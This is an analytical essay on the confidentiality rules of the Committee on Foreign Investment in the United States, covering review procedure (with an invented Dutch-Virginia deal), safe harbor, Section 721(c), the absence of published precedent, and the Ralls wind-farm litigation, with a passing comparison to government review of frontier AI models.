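# CFIUS Confidentiality, Unpublished Decisions and Their Lessons for Frontier AI Oversight

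## How a CFIUS review works and what the public sees

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS, or the Committee) is a US government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, clear it on conditions, or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the Committee. Its other members are the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming.

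An executive order created CFIUS in 1975, and Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) attributes the 1988 law largely to concern over Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. In 2018 Congress extended the process to some minority stakes and to land near military sites. The Committee's powers now rest on Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. That section requires the Committee to keep companies' filings confidential, and the Committee publishes no reasoned decisions. Since June 2026 the US government has also reviewed certain frontier AI models before release, again largely without publication, and CFIUS is the obvious older body to compare with these reviews.

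### Why companies file

Section 721 covers any purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It also covers some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, along with certain purchases and leases of real estate. The parties to most of these deals don't have to notify the Committee. They must file only when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of those sensitive businesses, or when the business makes a critical technology subject to export controls.

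A company that does not file takes a risk, though, because the Committee's jurisdiction to call in a deal never expires, as the law firm HSF Kramer reminds its clients. Committee staff search for deals that were not filed, known as non-notified transactions, and the President can order a buyer to sell long after the closing. The voluntary part of the system depends on giving companies that file and win clearance a safe harbor, which protects them from renewed review.

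Companies can file either a short declaration or a longer notice. A declaration generally runs to no more than five pages, has no filing fee, and obliges the Committee to respond within 30 days. The Committee may clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion on what they sent, a response lawyers call the "shrug". A notice requires far more information, may carry a fee, and starts the full review. The parties must decide which to file, and CFIUS declines in its filing guidance to give advisory opinions on the question.

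### One deal from filing to decision

Suppose that Brandsma, a privately owned Dutch engineering group, agrees to buy Tarrow, a Virginia company that makes pump controllers. Both companies are invented. Tarrow's products are not subject to export controls, so the companies do not have to file with CFIUS. But the Navy uses the controllers in its dry docks, so the lawyers on both sides recommend filing a notice.

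The companies first submit a draft filing. It includes the purchase agreement, charts of Brandsma's ownership up to its ultimate parent, and a separate document with the passport numbers and any foreign military service of Brandsma's directors and officers. Under the regulations as Treasury issued them in 2020, staff circulate this draft to every member of the Committee, so nine departments and offices know the deal in detail before any deadline starts to run. At this stage, the Committee has told Congress and the public nothing. Brandsma and Tarrow may disclose their own filing, but if a reporter asks, CFIUS will neither confirm nor deny that it has received one.

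A review of up to 45 days begins on the next business day after the notice is complete. Treasury tells the companies in writing when the review started and which agency will lead it, in this case the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days from acceptance of the notice to send the Committee an analysis of any threat the deal poses. The companies must answer follow-up questions within three business days unless staff give them more time.

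If no agency has an unresolved concern at the end of the review, the case ends there, as two in three did in 2025, counting declarations. Treasury tells the companies in writing that the Committee has concluded all action, but the public receives no notice. Congress is officially told of the deal for the first time at this point. Treasury and the lead agency must send a certified notice to the party leaders in both chambers and to senior members of the relevant committees, though they may combine a month's notices into one document. Those members can ask for a briefing on the finished case, and the same limits on disclosure then bind them and their staff.

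Tarrow's case moves to an investigation, which may last another 45 days, because the Defense Department has told the Committee's staff that it believes the deal threatens national security and that nothing has yet removed the threat. One member's belief is enough to open an investigation. If the Dutch state had controlled Brandsma, an investigation would have followed anyway, unless Treasury and the lead agency jointly found that the deal would do no harm. Treasury again notifies the companies in writing. In extraordinary circumstances, it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days.

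Most of the bargaining over conditions happens in this period. The Defense Department worries that Brandsma's engineers abroad could study drawings of equipment inside Navy docks. It proposes a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that Tarrow and Brandsma accept so that the Committee will clear the deal. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists the kinds of terms in use, and several would fit this case. Only authorized people would be allowed to see the drawings, Tarrow's network would stay separate from Brandsma's, and a government-approved security officer would work inside the company. Section 721 permits such an agreement only if the Committee determines that it resolves the concern, taking into account whether officials can verify and enforce it.

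The agencies that monitor a signed agreement know its terms, as does any outside auditor, and Tarrow's own staff may have to attend training on them. But CFIUS states on its confidentiality page that it will not disclose the outcome of a review to the public, including whether the review has ended or led to mitigation.

Suppose instead that day 85 arrives and the two sides are still arguing about the drawings. The companies can ask to withdraw the notice and file it again. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of notices* (2025), the Committee will ordinarily grant such a request, and a refiled notice counts as a new one. A case that has already used 85 days can then run for another 90. The rule doesn't limit how many times the parties may refile, so the statutory deadlines don't cap the total length of a review. The Committee can set a date for the second filing and impose interim protections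 while it waits. Congress gets no certified notice at this stage, since the Committee has to send one only when it concludes action. An attentive outsider might guess at trouble if the companies had announced a closing date and then missed it.

If the second round does not resolve the case either, the Committee can send it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The Committee does so when it recommends a prohibition, when its members cannot agree on a recommendation, or when it wants the President to decide. The President may block the deal only after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and finding that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, do not provide adequate means of dealing with the threat.

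The U.S. Code requires the President to announce the decision, even if it is to leave the deal alone. No other step in a case carries a comparable duty; the law otherwise directs the Committee to inform the parties, Congress, or both. The announcement covers only the decision, because the Committee's report to the President stays secret. Congress receives less by automatic report in these cases than in routine ones, because the certified report that normally follows an investigation is not due when the matter has gone to the President. The classified version of the next annual report must record any recommendation to prohibit the deal, but for a case that ends in January, that report may be a year and a half away. Members of Congress can still ask for a briefing once the case is over.

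Because the President's decisions are announced, outsiders can list every deal that a President has formally prohibited. The Congressional Research Service names all eleven, from a Chinese purchase of an aerospace company in 1990 to one of a semiconductor firm in 2026. Nobody could compile a similar official list of cleared deals, or list the deals that companies gave up under pressure. Parties who expect a referral to the President can ask to withdraw and then abandon the transaction, so the President has nothing to announce. In 2025, seven notices ended in abandonment after the Committee found no workable conditions or the parties refused the ones it offered, and two ended in a presidential order.

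If the Committee cleared Brandsma's purchase of Tarrow, the companies would have a letter saying so, and some members of Congress would have a certified notice that they may not share. The public version of the annual report leaves out names, so the deal would add one to its count of Dutch notices for the year and one to the count for its industry, or two to each if the companies had withdrawn and refiled. Unless Brandsma or Tarrow disclosed the review, no official public document would connect either of them with CFIUS.

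### What safe harbor protects

Companies go through the review to get the letter. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Finality of actions under section 721* (2025), the government gives up its power to suspend, prohibit or unwind a deal if the Committee tells the parties in writing that the deal is outside its jurisdiction, if the Committee tells them in writing that it has concluded all action, or if the President announces a decision not to intervene. A "shrug" in reply to a declaration meets none of these conditions, so companies that get one must choose between filing a full notice and closing without protection. A withdrawn notice gives no protection either.

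The Committee can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false or misleading material information, left material information out, or materially breached a mitigation agreement. For a breach, the monitoring agency must also certify that it occurred, and the Committee must find that no other remedy is adequate. A change of administration or a new view of the same facts is not grounds for reopening a deal.

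Prohibitions are not as final. President Biden barred the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump reopened the review and reversed the order.

Safe harbor also gives a private letter considerable legal weight. Anyone who later lends to Tarrow or buys it from Brandsma will want to know whether the government can still undo the original sale. The Committee will not tell them, so they have to ask the companies for the letter.

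### Submissions, outcomes and reasons

People who call CFIUS secretive may have any of three things in mind, and the arguments for and against secrecy differ for each.

Confidential submissions are the materials the parties give the Committee, such as Tarrow's drawings, Brandsma's ownership charts, the directors' passport numbers and the answers to staff questions. Section 721 expressly protects this material, even after the Committee clears a deal, rejects a notice or lets the parties withdraw.

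CFIUS does not disclose the outcome of a case, meaning whether it cleared the deal, imposed conditions, or approved a withdrawal that ended in abandonment. Although the government produces this information itself, CFIUS's position is that revealing an outcome would also reveal that someone filed.

The Committee does not publish its reasons for concluding that a deal did or did not endanger national security, or that a given set of conditions was enough. Such reasoning does exist inside the government. Any decision to impose conditions or refer a case must rest on an analysis of the threat, the vulnerability and the likely consequences, and members who dissent from the Committee's recommendation must justify their alternative in writing. For a clearance without conditions, Section 721 requires only a certification to Congress that all relevant national security factors received full consideration.

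Even the parties may not learn the reasons for the Committee's decision. They will learn a good deal while negotiating conditions, but the regulations on govinfo require Treasury only to tell them that the Committee has decided to conclude action. When the Committee fines a company, by contrast, the same regulations require a written explanation of the penalized conduct.

The outcome of a review, the companies' submissions and the Committee's explanation can each be disclosed without the others. When the President prohibits a transaction, the outcome becomes public, but the submissions and the Committee's report stay confidential. Two companies that announce their clearance in a press release also disclose the outcome. They could publish their entire notice as well, but not an explanation that the Committee never gave them. In principle, an agency could also explain why it accepted separate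 computer networks and a security officer as an answer to one kind of risk without naming Tarrow or publishing any drawings.

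## What the law keeps confidential, and the reason given

The secrecy around a case like Tarrow's comes from one sentence in Section 721(c). In the text on govinfo, that sentence covers any "information or documentary material filed with the President or the President's designee", which in practice means the Committee. It exempts this material from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records, and forbids making it public.

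FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. According to the Justice Department's FOIA guide, a statute can qualify by setting criteria for withholding or by naming particular types of matter. An exemption alone lets an agency refuse a request, but often leaves it free to release the record anyway. The ban in Section 721(c) removes that freedom, so Treasury officials could not publish Tarrow's drawings without the companies' consent, even if they came to think the public would benefit from seeing them.

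Treasury's regulation, 31 CFR 800.802, extends the statute's protection slightly. In FindLaw's copy, it protects material "submitted or filed", so it covers drafts and pre-filing consultations as well as the formal notice. The protection applies even if the Committee decides that it had no jurisdiction over the deal, and neither the statute nor the regulation sets an end date.

Section 721(c) sets no penalty for leaks. The regulation applies one from another part of the Defense Production Act, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, for a willful disclosure. That provision covers information obtained "under this section", meaning under the President's general power to demand business records, so someone prosecuted for leaking a CFIUS filing could argue that it doesn't apply. It also lets the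 President release information when withholding it would be against the interest of the national defense, an exception that Section 721(c) lacks.

The penalty is also less permanent than the confidentiality requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 721 among the few parts of the Act that never expire. The penalty provision is not on that list, so it lapses with the rest of the Act unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its text of a stopgap spending bill. That bill became law in September and funds the government only through December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

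### Who may see a filing

Section 721(c) has four exceptions. One depends on the parties' consent. The other three let particular readers, but not the public, see a filing.

Officials may disclose information relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, obtained 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in its lawsuit over its blocked purchase of four US companies, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. But if a court needs classified or privileged material to decide such a case, the government gives it only to the judges, and the court keeps it under seal.

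Congress may also receive filings. But proprietary information traceable to a particular company may go only to a congressional committee that has given assurances of confidentiality, unless the company agrees in writing to wider circulation.

The Treasury Secretary alone may authorize sharing information with other American or allied government bodies. The information must matter to the Committee's national security work, and the Secretary may share it only as far as national security requires. Treasury could, for example, share parts of the notice with the Dutch authorities to ask them about Brandsma, and nothing in Section 721(c) would oblige it to tell Brandsma. A Defense Department official could not share the notice this way on his own initiative.

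The last exception covers information that the parties have agreed to let third parties see. For example, a bank financing the purchase might want to hear from the government directly, and the companies could consent to that.

Before 2018, the law had exceptions to confidentiality only for legal proceedings and for Congress. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) added exceptions for other governments and for consent. It also urged Treasury to set up a formal process for exchanging information with allies, with regular meetings and data on specific technologies and the firms acquiring them. It added no exception for the general public. Yet the same statute introduced the first mandatory filings and required the Committee to set up a process for finding deals that nobody had filed, which made CFIUS less dependent on voluntary filings.

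Congress has since added a chapter on American investment abroad to the Defense Production Act, with a looser confidentiality rule. The rule closely follows Section 721(c), but in the version on CustomsMobile it lets the Treasury Secretary disclose information when doing so serves national security, for example by publishing anonymized data. Section 721(c) has no similar provision. CFIUS publishes anonymized figures every year because a different subsection requires it.

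### From what companies file to what the government writes

The statute protects what companies file, but Treasury treats much more as confidential. CFIUS lists the categories on its confidentiality page and gives a reason for most of them. The table shows those reasons next to the text of the statute.

| Category on the CFIUS page | Ground given | Support in the words of Section 721(c) |
|---|---|---|
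| Contents of a declaration or notice, and answers to follow-up questions | The parties provided them | Direct |
| Drafts, pre-filing consultations, answers to inquiries about unfiled deals | The parties submitted them | Direct, if "filed" includes "submitted", as the regulation assumes |
| The fact of a filing | CFIUS would not know it but for the filing | A reasonable reading |
| Mitigation agreements | They derive from the filing and often contain sensitive business information | Direct for the companies' information, a reading for terms the government wrote |
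| Internal memos | They derive from the filing and may be classified or deliberative | Direct for the companies' information, a reading for the government's analysis |
| Status and outcome | They reveal the fact of a filing | Depends on the reading above about the fact of a filing |
| Reports to the President | Executive privilege applies as well | A reading for the Committee's own analysis; privilege is a separate ground |

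The confidentiality claim on the CFIUS page depends mostly on the word "derivative", which does not appear in Section 721(c). In ordinary English, a Defense Department analyst's memo about the risk to Navy docks is not something that Tarrow filed. Treasury's best reply is that the statute protects "information" as well as documents, and information does not lose its protection when an official copies it into a memo. That justifies protecting any quotation from Tarrow's drawings, but not the analyst's next sentence, which might explain that a foreign owner's engineers should not have remote access to equipment inside a naval base.

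The strongest textual support for the broad reading is that section 721 holds members of Congress to the limits of subsection (c) when the Committee briefs them. Congress seems to have assumed that a briefing about a case would contain a lot of protected material. But Congress may have been thinking only of the companies' information in such a briefing, and the provision doesn't expressly protect the Committee's own conclusions.

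A 2025 ruling on another secrecy statute suggests how a court might approach the question. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) describes a FOIA case about the Commerce Department's decision to put two Chinese-owned chip companies on an export blacklist. The department argued that the Export Control Reform Act protected its records. Judge John Bates refused to grant the department judgment, partly because it had not shown that the Act protected those records. The ruling does not bind anyone on Section 721, and it did not order the files released. But a judge who took the same approach to CFIUS would want to know why each memo, or each part of one, counts as material that a company filed.

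Even if Treasury lost that argument, many memos would stay closed, because FOIA separately exempts classified records and internal deliberations, and the CFIUS page says its memos may contain both. The legal basis still matters because an agency can usually waive its protection for deliberations, and the government can declassify its own documents. If Section 721(c) covers the Committee's reasoning, Treasury may not publish it without a change in the law. If it covers only the companies' information, Treasury could already publish a carefully written explanation and has chosen not to. A Defense Department instruction, quoted in 2010 by the Federation of American Scientists' *Reviews of Foreign Investment in U.S. Remain "Obscure"*, fits the narrower view more easily. It calls for the department's part in CFIUS to be as transparent as possible and repeats the ban on disclosure for material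 that companies filed.

Treasury has a stronger case for keeping the fact of a filing confidential. When Brandsma and Tarrow send in a notice, they tell CFIUS that they are notifying the deal, which it would not otherwise know. But when staff read about an unfiled deal in a newspaper and open an inquiry, they know about both the deal and the inquiry before the companies have sent anything. The CFIUS page claims protection only for what companies submit in response, so by that test the law would not stop Treasury from announcing the inquiry.

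Outcomes are even less directly tied to the confidentiality rule, because companies don't file them. Treasury's reason for withholding an outcome is that it would reveal a filing, which no longer applies if the companies have already announced that they filed. An anonymous account of an outcome wouldn't reveal a filing either, unless readers could work out which deal it described. CFIUS's annual report already carries some of that risk. It lists a single declaration from an Estonian investor in 2025 and a single one in vegetable and melon farming, and a reader who followed either market closely might be able to name the companies. Congress requires this breakdown by country and industry, so it doesn't prove that Treasury may publish anything else, but it does show that the law tolerates some risk that readers will identify the companies.

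The companies may speak publicly about a review, and once they publish something they submitted, the regulation lets Treasury refer to it in public statements. In 2018 the chipmaker Qualcomm included in a securities filing a letter in which a Treasury official explained why a hostile bid by its rival Broadcom worried the Committee. Such disclosures are selective because the companies choose what to release and when. If Tarrow announced that CFIUS had raised only minor questions, Treasury could repeat that Tarrow had filed, but it could not quote the rest of the notice to correct any false impression.

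### The argument from voluntary filing

Treasury's public case for all this is about incentives. Its confidentiality page makes the points that disclosure can do companies serious commercial harm, that a promise of strict confidentiality encourages them to file in good time, and that the Committee relies heavily on companies filing voluntarily before they close their deals. Laid out in steps, with the last one supplied, the argument is:

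1. CFIUS depends on voluntary filings.
2. Publicity would deter companies from filing, or make them file late.
3. So filings must be secret.
4. So outcomes and reasons must be secret too.

CFIUS still depends on voluntary filings, though less than it did before 2018. Of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025, the parties stated that 51, or 36 percent, were mandatory. The total number of mandatory filings is higher, because companies can file a notice instead, and the law requires the annual report to count mandatory declarations but not mandatory notices. The threat of a fine gives companies that must file a reason to do so even without confidentiality. In 2025 the Committee made two formal findings that companies had broken the filing rules. Secrecy might still affect how candid companies are in mandatory filings, but that is not the argument Treasury makes.

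That leaves 89 voluntary declarations and an unknown share of the 207 notices. Would publicity have kept those companies away?

Suppose that Tarrow and Brandsma want to consult the Committee while they are still negotiating. If word got out, a rival might make a competing bid and Tarrow's engineers might start looking for other jobs. If Tarrow were publicly traded, its share price would move too. News of a failed review could do more lasting damage. Navy contractors might wonder what the government had found, and the next buyer might offer less for a company with a history of trouble at CFIUS. To avoid these risks, a cautious board could decide to close the deal without notifying the Committee and hope that it didn't find out.

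These dangers are greatest before the companies announce the deal. After the announcement, investors usually expect a filing if the buyer is foreign and the target sells to the Navy. Listed companies often tell investors themselves, because a merger agreement that makes CFIUS clearance a condition of closing becomes public when the company files it with the securities regulator. These companies file with CFIUS even though the market knows they will, but they control the wording of what they disclose and keep the contents of the notice to themselves. Their behavior therefore shows only that many companies can tolerate publicity about the fact of a filing.

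Safe harbor is a strong reason to file even if the review is public. A buyer planning to invest in Tarrow for twenty years, or to sell it in five, will want that protection. A fund making a small, short-term investment that looks harmless gains much less from it. If publicity deters filing, it probably deters investors like that fund first, and most of their deals would presumably have been cleared anyway.

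The risk a company takes by not filing depends on whether CFIUS would find the deal. According to its annual report, the Committee identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions in 2025 and examined 90 of them closely enough to decide whether to open an official inquiry. It opened 62 inquiries and then requested nine filings. In two more cases, the companies filed before it asked.

These figures can be read in two opposite ways. Fewer than one percent of the deals found in the search led to a filing, so a company could conclude that it would probably get away with not filing. If so, the threat of discovery is weak, CFIUS needs every other inducement it can offer, and Treasury is right to guard its promise of confidentiality. But the figures would be the same if almost all the deals that mattered had already been filed, and the search had mostly found purchases that were harmless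 or outside the Committee's jurisdiction. The report doesn't say how many of the thousands fell into either group. It does say that cases which begin this way are among the most complex the Committee handles, which gives Treasury's worry some weight, because the deals that companies choose not to file may be the ones the Committee would most like to see.

Secrecy also makes unfiled deals harder to find. CFIUS lists public tips and media reports among the sources it uses to detect them, but a competitor or journalist who suspects that a sensitive purchase went unfiled cannot check with the Committee. A public register would let outsiders see which deals were missing. We would need evidence to judge whether the extra tips would make up for the companies that a register scared off.

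Treasury's confidentiality page offers no data showing that publicity reduces filing. The 2025 figures provide no direct evidence either, because the ban on publication was in force all year and there is nothing to compare them with. The longer record doesn't help, since declarations fell from 164 in 2021 to 109 in 2023 and rose to 140 in 2025 under the same confidentiality rule. Other factors clearly have a large effect, and delay may be one of them. Government shutdowns stopped the clock on active cases from 2025 for more than 120 days in total, and Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) describes new measures, including a pre-filing consultation feature and an internal "shot clock", that Treasury hopes will reduce friction. A useful study would have to separate the effect of publicity from the effects of delay, cost and the general level of deal-making. Researchers could start by checking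 whether listed companies, whose filings the market often learns about, file less readily than private companies with similar deals.

Congress has already made public the outcome companies have most reason to fear, the President's decision to block a deal. This has been the case since 1988, and companies still file voluntarily, though the prospect of an announcement may well push some to withdraw.

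If Treasury is right that making filings public would keep companies away, CFIUS should protect the contents of a notice and, at least for a time, the fact that it exists. Publishing the record some years after closing would address most of the concern about rival bids and nervous staff, but not the concern about lasting damage to the reputation of a company that failed review.

Protecting companies does not require the Committee to keep its reasons secret, since an explanation does no harm to a company that readers cannot identify. But an explanation detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it concerns, particularly in an industry with four or five firms. That is a good reason to delay some explanations, write others in general terms and omit a few, but not to withhold them all. US antitrust agencies must also keep merger filings confidential, yet they publish their reasons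 when they challenge a deal.

### Intelligence sources and hostile buyers

Two other reasons for secrecy have less to do with companies' concerns about publicity, and they better justify keeping the Committee's reasoning confidential. Treasury's confidentiality page touches on the first only by mentioning classified information, and it does not mention the second.

The threat analysis in a full review may rely on secret sources. For example, Brandsma might look like an ordinary Dutch engineering group, but an informant might have told a US agency that a hostile state's military secretly directs one of its shareholders. If the Committee blocked the deal and explained why, the hostile state would learn that the link had been discovered and could start investigating who knew about it. Redacting the sensitive paragraph might not help, because if CFIUS normally gave reasons, withholding them here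 would suggest that intelligence lay behind the decision. Never explaining any decision avoids that signal. Such material can also be hard to sanitize. The law requires the annual report to assess whether foreign countries or companies are coordinating their purchases of critical technology firms, and the report for 2025 says that no meaningful unclassified summary is possible.

This is a strong reason to withhold what the Committee thinks about particular buyers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of the analysis, which covers the vulnerability of the American business and the consequences of harm. In Tarrow's case, the Committee would have learned most of what it needed about vulnerability from the company and the Navy, without an informant. It could publish general findings about vulnerability in every case and never comment on buyers, so that its silence about a particular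 buyer would reveal nothing. Classification rules also protect intelligence whether or not Section 721(c) covers the memo that contains it.

The worry about vulnerability is that hostile investors could learn from published reasons what to buy and how. For example, if the Committee published a finding that pump controllers give a foreign owner useful knowledge of Navy docks, hostile intelligence services would know to target the companies that make them. A series of published clearances would also show how much risk the Committee tolerates. A patient government could then have several funds each buy a stake just within that limit, in companies that matter only in combination. Congress has given the Committee power over any transaction structured to evade review, but staff can use that power only if they recognize the pattern, and a buyer who had studied fifty decisions would know which patterns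 to avoid.

CFIUS already publishes some of what such a buyer would want to know. Its annual report lists the features of a deal that raise concern, including a site near a military facility, repeated purchases in one supply chain and a history of business in sanctioned countries. Treasury evidently thinks such general guidance does more good than harm, so the remaining question is how much detail to publish, and the harm from detail depends on the decision. An account of which parts of a naval dock are most exposed would be dangerous in almost any form. An account of the conditions the Committee accepted for a private Dutch buyer is less useful to a hostile state, since its approval depended partly on who the buyer was. To exploit that account, the state would have to pass for someone like Brandsma, and the Committee asks for ownership charts up to the ultimate parent to catch such impostors.

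## What a published precedent is, and what CFIUS publishes instead

An explanation of the Brandsma decision would most benefit people outside the deal. Suppose a year later a Swedish firm wants to buy a Maryland company that makes valves for the same Navy docks. Its lawyers would want to know how the Committee treated Tarrow, because the two deals look alike. They would need a published precedent, which is a past decision that the deciding body makes public with enough facts and reasons for others to apply it to a new case.

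The facts about Tarrow's products, Brandsma's ownership and the drawings would let the lawyers judge how similar the two deals are, and the Committee's reasons would show which facts counted. If the Committee accepted separate computer networks because Brandsma is privately owned, a Swedish state fund can't expect the same terms, but if it accepted them because the drawings were out of date, ownership may hardly matter. To use the Tarrow decision as a guide, the lawyers would also need grounds to expect that the Committee treats like cases alike, or at least explains itself when it doesn't.

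The strength of the expectation depends on the kind of precedent. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the leading court ruling on CFIUS, shows the whole range. The judges had to follow three earlier decisions of their own court, so those decisions were binding precedent. They also studied rulings from two other appeals courts, which they were free to reject. Such rulings are persuasive precedent, which judges follow only if the reasoning is convincing and fits the case. On one question, the judges declined to rely on two past decisions of their own court because the earlier panels had never discussed it. On that question, those decisions are merely informative, which means they show what happened without requiring anyone to do the same again.

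If CFIUS published reasoned decisions, they would probably be persuasive at most, not binding, because the Committee would want to stay free to respond to new threats. Even persuasive decisions would help the valve maker's lawyers a great deal.

Inside the government, the Committee can already use its past cases this way. A Defense Department official negotiating with the valve maker could look up the conditions that Tarrow accepted and ask for the same ones, but Section 721 doesn't require him to. The Committee may be very consistent, but nobody outside the government can check, and companies can't cite Tarrow's terms if the official asks them for harsher ones.

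### Why no case law has formed

Officials can point out that the Committee analyzes the risk of each transaction separately and that the threat depends on the buyer. It could therefore reasonably clear one purchase of Tarrow and oppose another, and a reader who relied on the cleared case might be badly misled.

But judges in negligence cases also decide on particular facts, and a body of law developed because they published their reasoning about those facts. Deciding case by case would make CFIUS precedents narrow, but it doesn't explain why there are none.

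A more direct cause is that Section 721 does not require the Committee to publish its reasons. McCusker (2025) lists a duty to explain, along with strong judicial review, among the ordinary forms of accountability that CFIUS has largely lacked. The D.C. Circuit recounts that an earlier version of the law required the President to send Congress a written report on each decision whether to act. The legislators who negotiated the text in 1992 wanted Congress and the public to understand the policies behind those decisions. Congress has since replaced the written report with an entry in the annual report.

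Courts usually push agencies to explain their decisions, because a judge can set aside one that the agency has not justified. Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports an example from outside CFIUS. The Defense Department had labeled a drone-maker a Chinese military company and won in a lower court, but the D.C. Circuit partly overturned that ruling because the department had stated no public rationale.

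Section 721(e) removes most of that pressure from CFIUS. Paragraph (1) bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to suspend or prohibit a deal and the findings behind it. Under paragraph (2), as the Yale Journal on Regulation notes, challenges to other actions or findings under the section must go to the D.C. Circuit. Brower and Weigel (2025), in *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?*, argue that courts applying the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions, would probably not review the Committee's recommendation to the President, because a recommendation settles nobody's rights. They think a challenge to a penalty, or to an order the Committee issues under its own powers, would have a better chance.

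Few companies want to sue. A buyer with a clearance letter has no reason to, and Brower and Weigel observe that companies whose deals were in trouble have often made agreements with the Committee, sometimes to sell assets, to avoid the publicity of a presidential order. Judges therefore see hardly any CFIUS cases. When they do, Section 721(e) keeps them from addressing why the deal was dangerous, which is what the next buyer would most like to know.

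### Ralls and the wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for wind farms in Oregon. Both owners were executives in the Sany group, a Chinese manufacturer, and Ralls planned to use American wind farms to demonstrate Sany's turbines. Three of the sites lay within seven miles of a restricted airspace and bombing zone that the Navy maintains, and the fourth lay inside it. Ralls moved that wind farm after the Navy complained, but the new site was still within the restricted airspace.

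Ralls did not notify the Committee until June, after learning that the Defense Department would file a notice if Ralls didn't. On July 25 the Committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, remove its equipment and stay off the sites. In August it also forbade Ralls to sell the companies until Ralls had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations, and given the Committee a chance to object to the sale. The Committee did not disclose in either order what the danger was. On September 28 President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell.

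Ralls had already sued the Committee, and it now added the President as a defendant. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers, denied it equal protection and taken its property without due process. It also pointed to other foreign-owned turbines near the same airspace, and the government's lawyers later conceded that there were some. Ralls was complaining that the government had treated like cases differently, which a system of precedent is meant to expose.

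The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Section 721 barred Ralls's equal protection claim against the President's order, calling the statute "not the least bit ambiguous" about the role of the courts. Ralls didn't appeal that point. The court let the due process claim go forward at first, then rejected it in October 2013. The judge reasoned that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that a President might veto the deal, and had been able to make its case in its notice and in meetings with officials.

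The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in July 2014. According to Covington's *DC Circuit Calls for More Transparency in CFIUS Process* (2014), this was the first decision by a federal appeals court in a CFIUS case. The judges had to settle three questions:

1. *Could they hear the claim at all?* Section 721(e) protects the President's decision to prohibit a deal. The judges found no clear evidence that Congress also meant to block a constitutional challenge to the procedure leading up to that decision.
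2. *Did Ralls have property that the Constitution protects?* It did, because its rights under Oregon law became complete when the purchase closed. The government relied on a Supreme Court case about claims to Iranian assets, but those claims depended on licenses that the President could revoke at any time. Ralls's rights had no such condition attached.
3. *What procedure was Ralls entitled to?* The court turned to its own cases on groups that the State Department lists as foreign terrorist organizations. In one of them, it had required the department to show a group the unclassified evidence before depriving it of a small bank account. Ralls stood to lose property worth $6 million and had received no evidence at all.

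The court held that before a President prohibits a deal, the government must tell the company about the action, give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it respond. The meetings in 2012 were not enough, because Ralls could not answer concerns that nobody had told it about.

The ruling did not require the government to share classified evidence, and the judges wrote that the President need not disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. They admitted that they didn't know whether a better procedure would have changed the result. They also didn't require anyone to explain the decision to the public. Ralls later obtained thousands of pages as a party to the lawsuit.

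The D.C. Circuit also revived Ralls's claims against the Committee's own orders and returned them to the lower court. A ruling on those claims might have shown how far the Committee's powers reach, or what counts as an arbitrary order. But the government settled and let Ralls sell the wind farms to a buyer of its choice, so no court ruled on the claims.

The opinion gives only one clue to the Committee's reasoning. The judges inferred that location could not be the only reason for the Committee's order, because other foreign-owned wind farms were operating undisturbed near the same airspace. A lawyer advising the next foreign buyer of a wind farm could learn that much from the case, but would still have to guess whether the deciding factor was the owners' jobs at Sany, the turbines or something in a classified file.

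On procedure, by contrast, *Ralls* is a model precedent. Anyone can read its facts and reasoning, and lower courts in the circuit must follow it.

### What later cases have added

After *Ralls*, the Committee began sending companies what lawyers call a due process letter before it acts against them. According to Brower and Weigel, the letter contains an unclassified summary of the risks and the unclassified information that the Committee relied on, and it is usually sent at least a few days ahead. Brandsma would get one if the Committee were preparing to act against its deal, even though it filed before closing and may not yet own anything that the Constitution protects. The letter does not include Treasury's analysis of why the Committee has jurisdiction, although that analysis is unclassified.

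For years no court tested these letters. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued in 2020 over an order to sell the app's American business, arguing that the order reached far beyond the company ByteDance had bought in 2017. When Brower and Weigel wrote, that case had been on hold since 2021. Nippon Steel sued over President Biden's order on U.S. Steel, but President Trump reversed the order before any court ruled on it.

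In February 2026, the Justice Department sued for the first time to enforce an order under Section 721. The case concerned Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video walls for control rooms. The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) reports that every branch of the American military uses its products. Suirui, a Chinese technology company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter, and the Justice Department sued after Suirui missed the extended deadline.

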